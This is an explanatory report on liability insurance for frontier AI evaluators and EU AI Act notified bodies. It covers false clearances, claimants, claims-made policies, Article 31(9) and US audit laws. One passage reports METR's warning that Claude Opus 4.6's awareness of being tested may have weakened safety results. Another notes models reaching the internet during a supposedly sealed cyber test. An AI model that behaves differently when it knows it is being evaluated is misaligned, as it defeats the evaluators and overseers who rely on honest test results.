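# Professional liability insurance for AI evaluators and EU notified bodies

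## What is professional liability insurance, and why would an AI evaluator need it?

Professional liability insurance pays for claims that a professional's negligent work caused somebody a loss. Architects, accountants and lawyers commonly buy it. It is also called professional indemnity or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, depending on the trade and the country. An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests or audits an AI model, system or developer and reports a judgement, for instance that a model cannot yet help a beginner to build a weapon. Evaluators might now need this insurance too, because a judgement can be wrong and people whom the AI then harms may sue the evaluator.

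EU law already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance. These are certifiers that a member state has designated to check whether products meet EU law, and under the EU AI Act they check some high-risk AI systems. The requirement does not automatically apply to organisations that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that would let an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computers. It hires an evaluator, which tests the new model for three weeks and reports that the model is below that threshold. The developer releases the model. Five months later, a man with no training uses it to shut down a hospital group's network. Operations stop, a patient dies, and the group loses $20 million. It then emerges that the evaluator had set up its tests badly, so the model ran out of time on tasks it could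 have finished.

That report was a false clearance, a finding that a system is safe, compliant or below a capability threshold when it is not. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is a finding that a system is unsafe, non-compliant or above a threshold when it is not. A false alarm does not kill patients, but it can cost the developer months of sales and drive its customers to a rival.

Published findings tend to be more hedged than the one in this example. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also warned that the model's awareness that it was being tested might have weakened Anthropic's results. Evaluators sometimes find against the developer too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI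 automating research was very low, it did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Hedges like these have some legal value, since a report is harder to fault later if its limitations are stated in it.

Even a careful, competent evaluator can clear a dangerous model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a system may be capable of worse behaviour than an evaluation finds, and that testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days. Findings also go out of date when the developer changes the model, so a report that was accurate when written can mislead its readers a month later.

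### Who pays evaluators, and who relies on them

Capability testers such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular measure what a frontier model can do, or tends to do, in areas such as cyberattack, biology and deception. They are funded by philanthropy and by developers, in proportions that vary a good deal. METR is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens (units of model use) that they supply. Other testers accept fees. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to every outside assessor, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. The developer relies on the findings first, when it decides whether and how to release a model. Customers, investors and governments often learn of them through the system card, a document that developers publish with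 a new model.

Auditors of safety procedures examine whether the developer keeps its safety promises, protects its models from theft and acts on incidents. The developer usually pays for these audits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators from the consultancy Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The Accenture team will test models as well as check commitments, so one contract can cover both jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

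More of these contracts are coming. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six developers have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, although the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Boards, regulators and business customers are the obvious readers of the audit reports.

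Certifiers, such as the EU's notified bodies, check a product against written legal requirements before it goes on sale and issue a certificate if it passes. EU law calls this check conformity assessment. The company that wants the certificate pays for the work, and buyers and public authorities then rely on the certificate. Where the law requires a notified body, the product cannot lawfully go on sale without the certificate.

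Because the client pays, an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, which probably makes false clearances more likely than false alarms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers with the banks that chose and paid their own credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. US laws and bills use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI risk. Most of the people harmed by a false clearance are not parties to the contract between the evaluator and its client.

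### Who could sue

The client can sue over either mistake. It would claim lost sales after a false alarm, or try to recover what it had to pay the hospital after a false clearance, arguing that it released the model because of the evaluator's report. Brundage and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a company sues over an adverse finding that the auditor made in good faith, because the finding hurt its products or share price. Even a hopeless suit costs money to defend.

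Some users and investors will read an evaluator's conclusions and act on them, even though they have no contract with the evaluator. They may also take the conclusions to mean more than the evaluator said. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement of a system. (Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in strict standards for them.) Readers also often see a summary instead of the report. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, and writes up many of the results in its own system cards, so an investor may rely on a sentence that the evaluator never wrote.

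Injured strangers, such as the dead patient's family, have usually never heard of the evaluator. They would sue the criminal, who has no money, as well as the wealthy developer and perhaps the evaluator. Testing can also put strangers at risk even when the evaluator's report is accurate. OpenAI reported that a misconfigured environment at Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, let models reach the public internet during a cyber exercise that was meant to be sealed off.

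The last likely claimant is the client's own insurer. If it pays the hospital on the developer's behalf, it can then use subrogation, an insurer's right to sue a third party that it blames for a loss it has paid. The insurer may also have relied on a clean report from the evaluator when it priced the developer's policy, in which case it will scrutinize that report after a large loss. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to use audits to decide whether to cover frontier developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a precedent. Fire insurers needed honest assessments of a dangerous new technology, so they backed the electrical testing bureau, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories.

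Most of these claimants would plead negligence. They would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable evaluator would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm. The Institute for Law and AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes the duty as a general one to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injury. Purely financial losses, like an investor's, are usually harder to recover. According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Frontier evaluation has few settled standards, so the two sides would probably bring in rival experts to argue about what a careful tester does, which is expensive.

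An evaluator can shift some of this risk by contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the evaluation agreement could protect evaluators from liability for testing within the agreed scope and for reporting through agreed channels. Such a term can block claims by the developer, but it doesn't bind the patient's family, who never signed the agreement.

### How a policy works

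The remaining risk falls on organisations with little money to cover it. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and note that auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers. Their liability may far exceed their fees, which could lead them to turn down the riskiest models, where outside testing is most valuable. Insurance replaces part of that exposure with a yearly premium, and the policy's wording determines how much.

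The core of the policy is the insuring clause. In a sample US wording that PropertyCasualty360 (2018) analyses, the insurer promises to pay the loss for which the insured is legally liable, above a set first slice, when a claim meets all of these conditions:

- somebody first makes the claim during the policy period, or during an agreed extension;
- the claim alleges a wrongful act that took place on or after a date named in the policy and before the policy ended;
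- the insured reports the claim to the insurer as the policy requires.

The wrongful act must also arise from the professional services that the policy covers. If an evaluator's policy describes its business as "IT consulting", the evaluator may have to argue that this includes clearing a model for biological risk. Embroker's *E&O Insurance for AI Consultants*, a broker's marketing page, recommends matching the cover to the work actually done. It lists disputes over missed risks, inadequate checks on a vendor and poorly explained limitations as typical sources of claims. These resemble mistakes an evaluator could make, though the page is about business consultants and does not discuss model testing.

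Most professional liability policies are claims-made, which means the policy in force when a claim arrives pays, as long as the mistake occurred after an agreed start date called the retroactive date. Insurance Journal's *Retroactive Period Serves to Limit Liability Period* (2009) explains that insurers moved to this design for two reasons. Claims under the older policies could arrive long after a policy had expired, which made the risk hard to assess, and courts struggled to decide whether the date of the mistake, its discovery or the injury should count.

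In the hospital case, the evaluator runs its tests in March 2027, the attack comes in September 2027, and the hospital group sues in February 2028. Under claims-made cover, the 2028 policy has to pay. But if the evaluator changed insurers on 1 January 2028 and accepted that day as its new retroactive date, neither insurer pays, because the old policy has expired and the new one excludes work done before it began. A new insurer can agree to honour the old date, an arrangement that Open Exam Prep's *11.6 Professional Liability Insurance* calls prior-acts coverage. Claims-made cover also means that if the insurer adds an AI exclusion (a clause that removes cover for losses connected with artificial intelligence) at renewal, the evaluator can lose protection for tests it finished years before.

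The evaluator pays the first part of each loss itself, and this amount is called the excess or retention. The insurer then pays up to a limit. Policies normally have two limits, one for each claim and one for all claims in the policy period. Many policies treat claims that arise from the same mistake as a single claim, so if one bad report leads to a thousand injuries, a single per-claim limit may have to cover them all.

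A policy's limit may or may not include lawyers' and experts' fees. If it does, every dollar the insurer spends on defence reduces what is left for damages. The State Bar of Michigan says US lawyers' policies generally work this way. For example, an evaluator has an excess of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million per claim, and the hospital group's claim costs $400,000 to defend and settles for $900,000.

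| | Defence costs inside the limit | Defence costs outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the claim | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Excess, paid by the evaluator | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Paid by the insurer | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Shortfall, paid by the evaluator | $250,000 | $0 |

When defence costs count toward the limit, the first claim also reduces the amount left for other claims that year. If the yearly total is $1.5 million and the first claim uses $1 million, $500,000 is left for an unrelated second claim. If the insurer then spends $350,000 on defence, only $150,000 remains for damages. Defence costs count even when the evaluator wins, so defeating a claim after $600,000 of legal and expert work still uses up more than half of a $1 million limit.

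Policies commonly exclude deliberate or fraudulent acts, problems the insured already knew about when it bought the cover, fines, and promises that go beyond what the law would otherwise require. An evaluator that guarantees a model's safety, instead of reporting test results, risks losing cover under the last of these exclusions. Many E&O policies also exclude bodily injury and property damage. That matters little to a bookkeeper, but in the hospital case it could leave the evaluator without cover for the family's claim, which is the one a jury would feel most strongly about.

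Claims can also arrive after an evaluator has closed, when it no longer has a current policy to pay them. It can buy run-off cover, also called tail cover or an extended reporting period, which lets it report late claims about old work. The insurer Hiscox offers periods of one, two or three years. Sampson's *Professional Indemnity Mechanics* gives six years as the typical recommendation in Britain. The extension does not necessarily increase the total amount available for claims. In an example in DHIA's *Claims-Made and Reported Policies 101*, a five-year extension ends at once if claims use up the limit. A nonprofit that closes because its donors have left would also struggle to pay for six more years of insurance.

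Other business policies fill few of these gaps. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage from the ordinary running of a business, such as a visitor's fall on the stairs, and often excludes professional services. Product liability insurance covers sellers of goods, who can be liable for a defective product even if they were not negligent. It therefore suits a developer better than an evaluator, which sells a judgement. Cyber insurance mainly covers intrusions and data breaches, so it is more likely to help an evaluator if someone steals a developer's confidential files from it than if its report is wrong.

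## What insurance does the EU AI Act require of notified bodies?

Article 31(9) of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies, which certify AI systems, to take out "appropriate liability insurance for their conformity assessment activities", whereas most AI evaluators can choose whether to insure against their own mistakes. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, a European Commission page that gives the law as of 27 July 2026, lists two exceptions. A notified body needs no policy if the member state where it is established assumes the liability under national law, or if that state is itself directly responsible for the conformity assessment.

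That sentence is the whole insurance rule. It sets no minimum sum and does not list the losses a policy must cover. It also omits terms that a payout often depends on, such as the excess, the retroactive date and run-off cover after a body closes.

### How much cover is "appropriate"?

The AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance but does not define "appropriate". Suppose two notified bodies certify face-recognition systems. The first has a policy with a limit of €10 million per claim, with defence costs covered on top. The second has a policy with a limit of €500,000 for the whole year, including defence costs, and an AI exclusion. Both have liability insurance, so the second breaks the rule only if its policy is not "appropriate".

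The AI exclusion looks like a clear breach. A notified body's conformity assessment activities under the Act consist of assessing AI systems, so a policy that excludes AI-related losses covers almost none of them. The €500,000 limit is harder to judge. A strict authority could argue that the cover has to match the harm a wrong certificate might do, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But the EU's earlier medical device rules tied the amount of cover to the level of risk, and lawmakers left that wording out of the AI Act. A body with a small policy could fairly argue that the omission was deliberate.

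The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act (available on IPEX, the parliamentary document exchange) lists planned guidelines on the competences and designation procedure of conformity assessment bodies. The Commission could use them to explain what an authority should look for in an insurance policy.

The AI Act sets no minimum amount of cover in euros for notified bodies, though EU law does for some other professions. The Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 requires insurance brokers to hold professional indemnity cover, or a comparable guarantee, that is valid across the EU. It set the minimum at €1.25 million per claim and €1.85 million a year, and these figures have since risen with inflation.

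Member states can fill the gap, since each country's notifying authority, which designates and supervises notified bodies, decides applications. Published national rules may not help an applicant much, though. In Germany, an authority called ZLS designates the bodies that certify many kinds of product. Its *Regeln zur Erteilung der Befugnis für Notifizierte Stellen und GS-Stellen* (2021) describes the procedure, but covers product safety in general, not AI. The document does not mention insurance, and it refers applicants to a form and a list of attachments for the detailed requirements.

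Differences between countries' insurance requirements could matter because a certificate from any notified body is valid across the whole EU. If one country accepts a €500,000 policy and another requires €5 million, a company that wants to become a notified body has a reason to set up in the first country.

### Which work has to be insured

The insurance duty in Article 31(9) applies only to conformity assessment, not to the training, voluntary AI labels and private testing that large certification companies also sell.

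Even a policy that covers conformity assessment can leave out some of the systems a body assesses. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, which added a list of codes that define which systems each body may assess. Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition each have a code, and so do technologies such as image processing and generative AI. A careful body would check that the services described in its policy match its codes. If it gains the code for generative AI in 2028 while its policy still describes "testing of image-recognition software", it will be allowed to do work that its insurer never agreed to cover.

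Under Article 33 of the Act, a notified body that subcontracts part of an assessment must ensure that the subcontractor also meets the requirements of Article 31, including insurance. A small testing firm could therefore need a policy before running a few weeks of accuracy tests for a notified body. The notified body remains fully responsible for the subcontractor's work.

The exception for states that do the assessment themselves applies, for example, when a police, immigration or asylum authority plans to use a biometric system that needs an outside check. Article 43 then requires a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces the rules for products on the market, to act as the notified body. A national authority in that role needs no liability insurance. The exception for states that assume a private body's liability depends on national law, and a government might use it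 if insurers refused to sell cover.

### Where the wording came from

The insurance clause comes from Decision No 768/2008/EC, a set of model provisions that the EU uses when it drafts product laws. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act follows this template so that its checks can fit into those that already exist for toys, lifts and other products. Article R17(9) of the Decision requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, with the same two exceptions, but it lacks the word "appropriate" and the reference to conformity assessment activities.

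The Medical Devices Directive of 1993, which predates the template, already required notified bodies to have civil liability insurance, unless the state took on the liability or carried out the inspections itself.

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which replaced that directive after the scandal over faulty PIP breast implants, is stricter. Section 1.4 of its Annex VII opens with nearly the same sentence as the AI Act, then adds conditions. The scope and total value of the insurance must correspond to the amount of work the body does and the countries where it does it, and be in proportion to the risk of the devices it certifies. A body that certifies pacemakers should therefore carry more cover than one that certifies hearing aids. The policy must also cover cases in which the body may have to withdraw, restrict or suspend a certificate.

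| | 2008 template, Article R17 | AI Act, Article 31(9) | Medical Devices Regulation, Annex VII, section 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover must be "appropriate" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cover must be for conformity assessment activities | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Value depends on the risk of the products | No | No | Yes |
| Value depends on the amount and geographic spread of the work | No | No | Yes |
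| Must cover withdrawn or suspended certificates | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum sum in euros | None | None | None |
| Exceptions where the state is liable or does the assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Medical device law requires a notified body's insurance to cover cases where it has to withdraw or suspend a certificate. The AI Act omits this condition, which is probably the one AI certifiers will need most. If a notified body learns that an emotion-recognition system it certified performs badly on older people, it may have to suspend the certificate under Article 44 of the AI Act. The provider then loses sales and may sue. A body that isn't sure its insurer would pay for such a claim has a reason to wait for more evidence while people go on using the system.

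The difference matters less for AI in medical devices. The AI check is part of the medical device assessment, so the body that does it already has to meet the stricter insurance clause. If a body certifies only biometric systems, Article 31(9) is the one insurance clause it has to meet.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

The Act requires conformity assessment only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and many of those assessments don't involve a notified body. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For nearly all of these uses, according to Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) checks its own compliance without an outside assessor.

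A provider of a biometric system, by contrast, may assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with official recognition, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. If neither exists, or if the provider applies only part of them, it must hire a notified body. Demand for biometric certificates therefore depends heavily on how quickly the standards arrive. The European Parliament and Council gave delays to the standards as one of their reasons for amending the Act. Once the standards are ready, many of these providers may stop using notified bodies.

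AI inside other products follows a different procedure. Eleven EU product laws remain on the relevant list, covering goods such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Machinery was also on the list until the omnibus moved the AI requirements for machines into machinery law. An AI system in one of these products counts as high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product law requires an outside assessment. The manufacturer then follows the usual procedure for that product, which also covers the AI requirements.

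Some dangerous products need no outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt even when they belong to a high-risk class. An AI safety component in an exempt device is not high-risk under the AI Act, so no certifier has to assess it. Some product laws also let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. Since the omnibus, recital 20 has made clear that a manufacturer keeps this option when its product contains high-risk AI, but the standards it applies must also cover all of the AI requirements.

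Where a notified body does take part, the amendments may have increased the number of mistakes it could make. Under the original Act, a body that checked AI in a product had to examine the technical documentation, but not always the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for keeping the product safe. Jacobs and colleagues called for both checks because an AI system can change after a one-off inspection. They also warned that the Commission's draft of the omnibus would have let some bodies examine the procedures without testing the AI. The final text requires both checks and adds continuing surveillance of the procedures. This is better for safety, but it also gives claimants more grounds for a claim. For example, a patient could allege that the body missed a fault at a surveillance visit three years after certification.

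These rules don't require notified bodies to certify general-purpose models as such, or to test for the dangerous capabilities that frontier evaluators look for. But a frontier developer could still need a notified body for a finished product. If it builds an emotion-recognition system on its own model and no harmonised standards are available, the omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the developer pays that body directly. The insurance exceptions mention only member states, so the body apparently still needs its own policy when it works for the Commission.

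### Dates and designations

The insurance duty is already in force, but the requirements that notified bodies will check systems against are not. The omnibus postponed those requirements without changing the start date for the rules on notified bodies.

- 2 August 2025: the rules on notified bodies, including Article 31(9), began to apply.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk requirements begin to apply to the uses in Annex III, including biometrics. The original date was 2 August 2026.
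- 28 January 2028: bodies that certify products under the sector laws must have applied for designation under the AI Act.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in products. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The omnibus left Article 31 unchanged but amended the articles around it. Article 28 now provides for a single application where a company wants designation under both the AI Act and a sector law that allows single applications. Article 29 lets a body use the documents from an existing designation to speed up a new one, and Article 30 refers to the new codes.

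The change to Article 43 matters more for insurance. A body that already certifies products such as lifts may now assess the AI inside them before it is designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked it against four paragraphs of Article 31. These cover independence, conflicts of interest, integrity and competence, but not insurance. The body will normally have a policy because of its sector law, but nobody has to confirm that the policy covers AI.

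It is unclear how much work will take place on this basis. A recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself only sets the deadline for applying. Either way, manufacturers don't have to meet the AI requirements until August 2028. The certificates most at risk are those a manufacturer gets before then from a body whose AI cover no authority has examined.

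Few bodies, if any, seem to have been designated under the AI Act yet. Each member state first has to name the authorities that will apply the Act, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute keeps an overview of those named so far. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the omnibus that national arrangements for conformity assessment were running late. After the political deal on the omnibus, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could start only once the EU and national governments had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices, though its members would do the assessments and so have an interest in a longer timetable. If Team-NB is right, notifying authorities have had almost no occasion to decide whether an AI certifier's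 insurance policy is appropriate.

### How authorities check the insurance

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It describes the assessments it plans to carry out and the types of AI system involved, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is a formal finding by a country's sole national accreditation body that a certifier meets the relevant international standard. According to the text of Article 29 in SpringLex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, a company without a certificate must instead provide all the documents needed to verify and regularly monitor its compliance with Article 31. Its insurance policy would be an obvious document to include.

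A certificate may give the authority less information about insurance than the documents would. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, for assessments under the AI Act's own procedure. Clause 4.3 requires certifiers to have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves, to cover liabilities from their operations. A certifier could therefore be accredited with reserves and no insurance policy. Under Article 32 of the AI Act, a body that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet Article 31, but only as far as the standard covers the same requirements. The authority should therefore still ask to see a policy.

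The faster route for existing bodies has a similar weakness. A lift certifier can reuse the paperwork from its current designation, which may well include its insurance certificate. But the insurer may have priced that policy years ago for mechanical inspections.

In Germany, the designating authority ZLS first reads the application, then visits the applicant to check its procedures, equipment and staff, sometimes with outside experts. People who did not carry out the assessment then decide whether to designate the applicant. In ZLS's experience, the most important criteria are independence, access to test equipment, enough staff and technical competence. Insurance is not on that list, which suggests that a busy authority may settle for proof that a policy exists, without reading its exclusions.

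The check also has to continue after designation. ZLS grants designations for up to five years, whereas most liability policies last for one. During that time, ZLS reviews documents, makes further visits and sometimes watches a body carry out an assessment. Bodies must tell ZLS promptly about important changes in their business. Article 29 of the AI Act similarly requires them to update their documentation whenever relevant changes occur. An AI exclusion added at renewal ought to count as a relevant change, but the authority will learn of it only if someone at the body reads the new wording and reports it.

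### What happens to a body without cover

Losing its designation would probably hurt a notified body more than any fine. Under Article 36, a notifying authority that has sufficient reason to think a body no longer meets Article 31 must investigate without delay. It tells the body its objections and gives it a chance to respond. If the authority confirms the failure, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body then has ten days to inform the providers concerned.

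Those providers may have done nothing wrong, and the Act gives them some time. After a withdrawal, a properly issued certificate can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for it. A replacement might be hard to find because few notified bodies are operating. An authority could well hesitate to withdraw a designation over an insurance gap if it knows that doing so would force dozens of products off the market.

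Under Article 99(4), a notified body that breaches Article 31 can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the omnibus extended this rule to companies one size larger. A certifier with 100 staff and a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000, while a certification group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The fines do not go to people harmed by a faulty system.

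These penalties work best against a body that wants to stay in business, since the authority cannot withdraw the designation of one that has already closed. A certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in a product, so claims may well arrive after the body has closed. If its policy was claims-made, it would need run-off cover to pay them, which the Act does not expressly require.

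### Why compulsory cover gives nobody a right to sue

Suppose a stadium's certified face-recognition system wrongly matches a supporter to a list of violent offenders, and guards break his arm as they remove him. He later learns that the notified body skipped part of its assessment, and that the Act required the notified body to carry insurance.

A liability policy pays only what the insured legally owes, and Article 31(9) does not itself make a notified body liable to anyone. National law determines whether a certifier owes a duty of care to people other than its client, what an injured person must prove and how long they have to sue. If the courts hold that a certifier answers only to its client, the insurer owes the injured person nothing, even under a generous policy that fully meets the Act. The outcome of the litigation over PIP breast implants depended largely on whether the certifier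 owed a duty of care to people other than its client.

The clause also does not let the supporter claim directly from the insurer. By contrast, the EU's Motor Insurance Directive gives injured people a direct claim against the insurer of the driver responsible, and since its 2021 revision it has required cover of at least €1.3 million per injured person or €6.45 million per accident. Lawmakers wrote those rules so that accident victims would get paid. Article 31(9) reads more like a test of whether a certifier is a solid business, because it appears in a list of organisational requirements, between a paragraph on procedures and one on integrity and competence. National insurance law may still give the supporter a direct claim, for instance if the certifier is insolvent.

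The supporter would do better to claim first against the company that made the system. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, passing a conformity assessment does not protect a company from product liability, under which an injured person need not prove negligence. The company or its insurer might then try to recover the money from the notified body. Their chances would depend partly on the certification contract, which may cap what the body owes the company. Article 31 does not prohibit such a cap, though national law may limit it. If the cap were €100,000, the company could recover no more than that, even if the body had a €5 million policy. The cap would not normally bind the supporter.

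## Must evaluators of frontier models be insured?

The main EU and US rules on outside testing of frontier models do not appear to require evaluators to buy insurance. Most cover an evaluator's competence and independence but not how it would pay for a mistake. One bill in the US Congress would stop victims of a catastrophe from suing certain licensed evaluators, except for wilful misconduct.

### The gap in EU law

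The insurance duty in Article 31(9) of the AI Act applies to notified bodies, which do not certify general-purpose models. If a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer may use its own staff for these evaluations.

Developers can sign the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. A qualified evaluator must know the risk area, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's secrets, but the code does not require insurance. It excuses a developer that searched early and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. So if evaluators refused work because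 they could not get insurance, signatories could release models without outside tests and still follow the code.

The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate models, and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do this. The Act requires these experts to be competent, objective and independent of AI developers, but not insured, so any duty to insure would have to come from their contracts. Under the Commission's standard service contract, contractors must carry any insurance the law requires, plus any extra cover that is standard practice in their industry. A frontier evaluator may therefore have to carry very little insurance, because the law requires none and the industry is too young to have a standard practice.

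### Audit laws in the US states

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on 7 July 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audits start in 2028 and only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Another law firm, Cooley, summarises the requirements for the auditor as suitable expertise, freedom from specified conflicts of interest, and methods that meet generally accepted auditing standards, with no mention of insurance.

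An Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, a narrower question than whether the model is safe. But the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so many strangers could read and rely on it. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits. The findings could also become evidence against an auditor that missed something. The attorney general's exclusive power covers violations of the Act, so someone could probably still sue the auditor for ordinary negligence.

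California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Under the signed text, as reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), an applicant must show its qualifications and describe its methods, and the agency must consider the applicant's expertise and independence. The law does not mention insurance, but the criteria it lists are a minimum, so the agency could perhaps add proof of cover.

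SB 813, as signed, gives neither developers nor IVOs protection in injury suits. Early versions would have given some to developers of certified models, and older accounts of the bill still describe that protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. The law also does not make anyone liable merely for departing from one of its standards, although a claimant could cite the departure as evidence of carelessness.

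AB 1405 affects auditors' daily business more. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must file its contact details, certifications, operating procedure and a description of its services, among other things, but not an insurance certificate or any other proof that it could pay a claim. Accountancy firms may have cover anyway, since California separately requires those organised as limited liability partnerships to hold insurance or other security against claims, but a small nonprofit evaluator has no equivalent duty.

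The register also leaves out much of frontier testing. It covers only audits that check the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer voluntarily asks an evaluator to test whether its model can find software vulnerabilities, that test probably does not count. Auditors must keep their records of covered audits for ten years and follow widely recognised standards where they exist. Both rules help a claimant, who can measure the work against the standards and use the records to check whether the auditor met them.

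Connecticut will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031, in which its consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires applicants to describe their methods, staff and governance, and does not mention insurance. The commissioner may ask for additional information, which could include a policy. (An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explains that this pilot replaces a similar one in an earlier bill, SB 5.)

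In a private suit over injury or property damage, evidence of a Connecticut verification is admissible if the harm falls within its scope. A developer might show the jury its verification, which would give the injured person good reason to attack the IVO's methods. The state can also withdraw its approval of an IVO if a verified model causes the harm the IVO was supposed to check for and a material deficiency in the IVO's process was the cause. That finding would greatly help anyone suing the IVO.

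The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), as introduced in March, would create a presumption against liability when a licensed IVO had verified the model for the risk that caused the injury. A claimant could overcome the presumption with evidence. The bill does not specify whose liability the presumption covers. Developers are the obvious beneficiaries, but an IVO accused of careless verification might also invoke it, using that same verification as its defense.

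| | Must developers use an outside evaluator? | Insurance for the evaluator | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly, for large frontier developers | Not in Cooley's summary | Only the attorney general can enforce the Act |
| California SB 813 | No | Not required | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Not required | No shield |
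| Connecticut pilot | No | Not required | Verification is admissible in some private suits |
| Minnesota SF 4636 (bill) | No | Not required | Presumption against liability for verified models |

In the White House accord of September 2026, six developers promised to hire external auditors. The accord is not a law, so whether those auditors need insurance will depend largely on the audit contracts. Big companies often ask suppliers for proof of insurance. That insurance would protect a developer if the auditor lost the developer's files, but a $5 million policy would make little difference to a company worth hundreds of billions.

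### The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would regulate frontier developers nationwide. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The text of 22 July 2026 is still worth reading closely because it deals directly with an evaluator's liability.

The bill creates two kinds of outside review. Under section 4(c), a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. Under section 5, the developer must also retain a licensed IVO if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO judges whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months.

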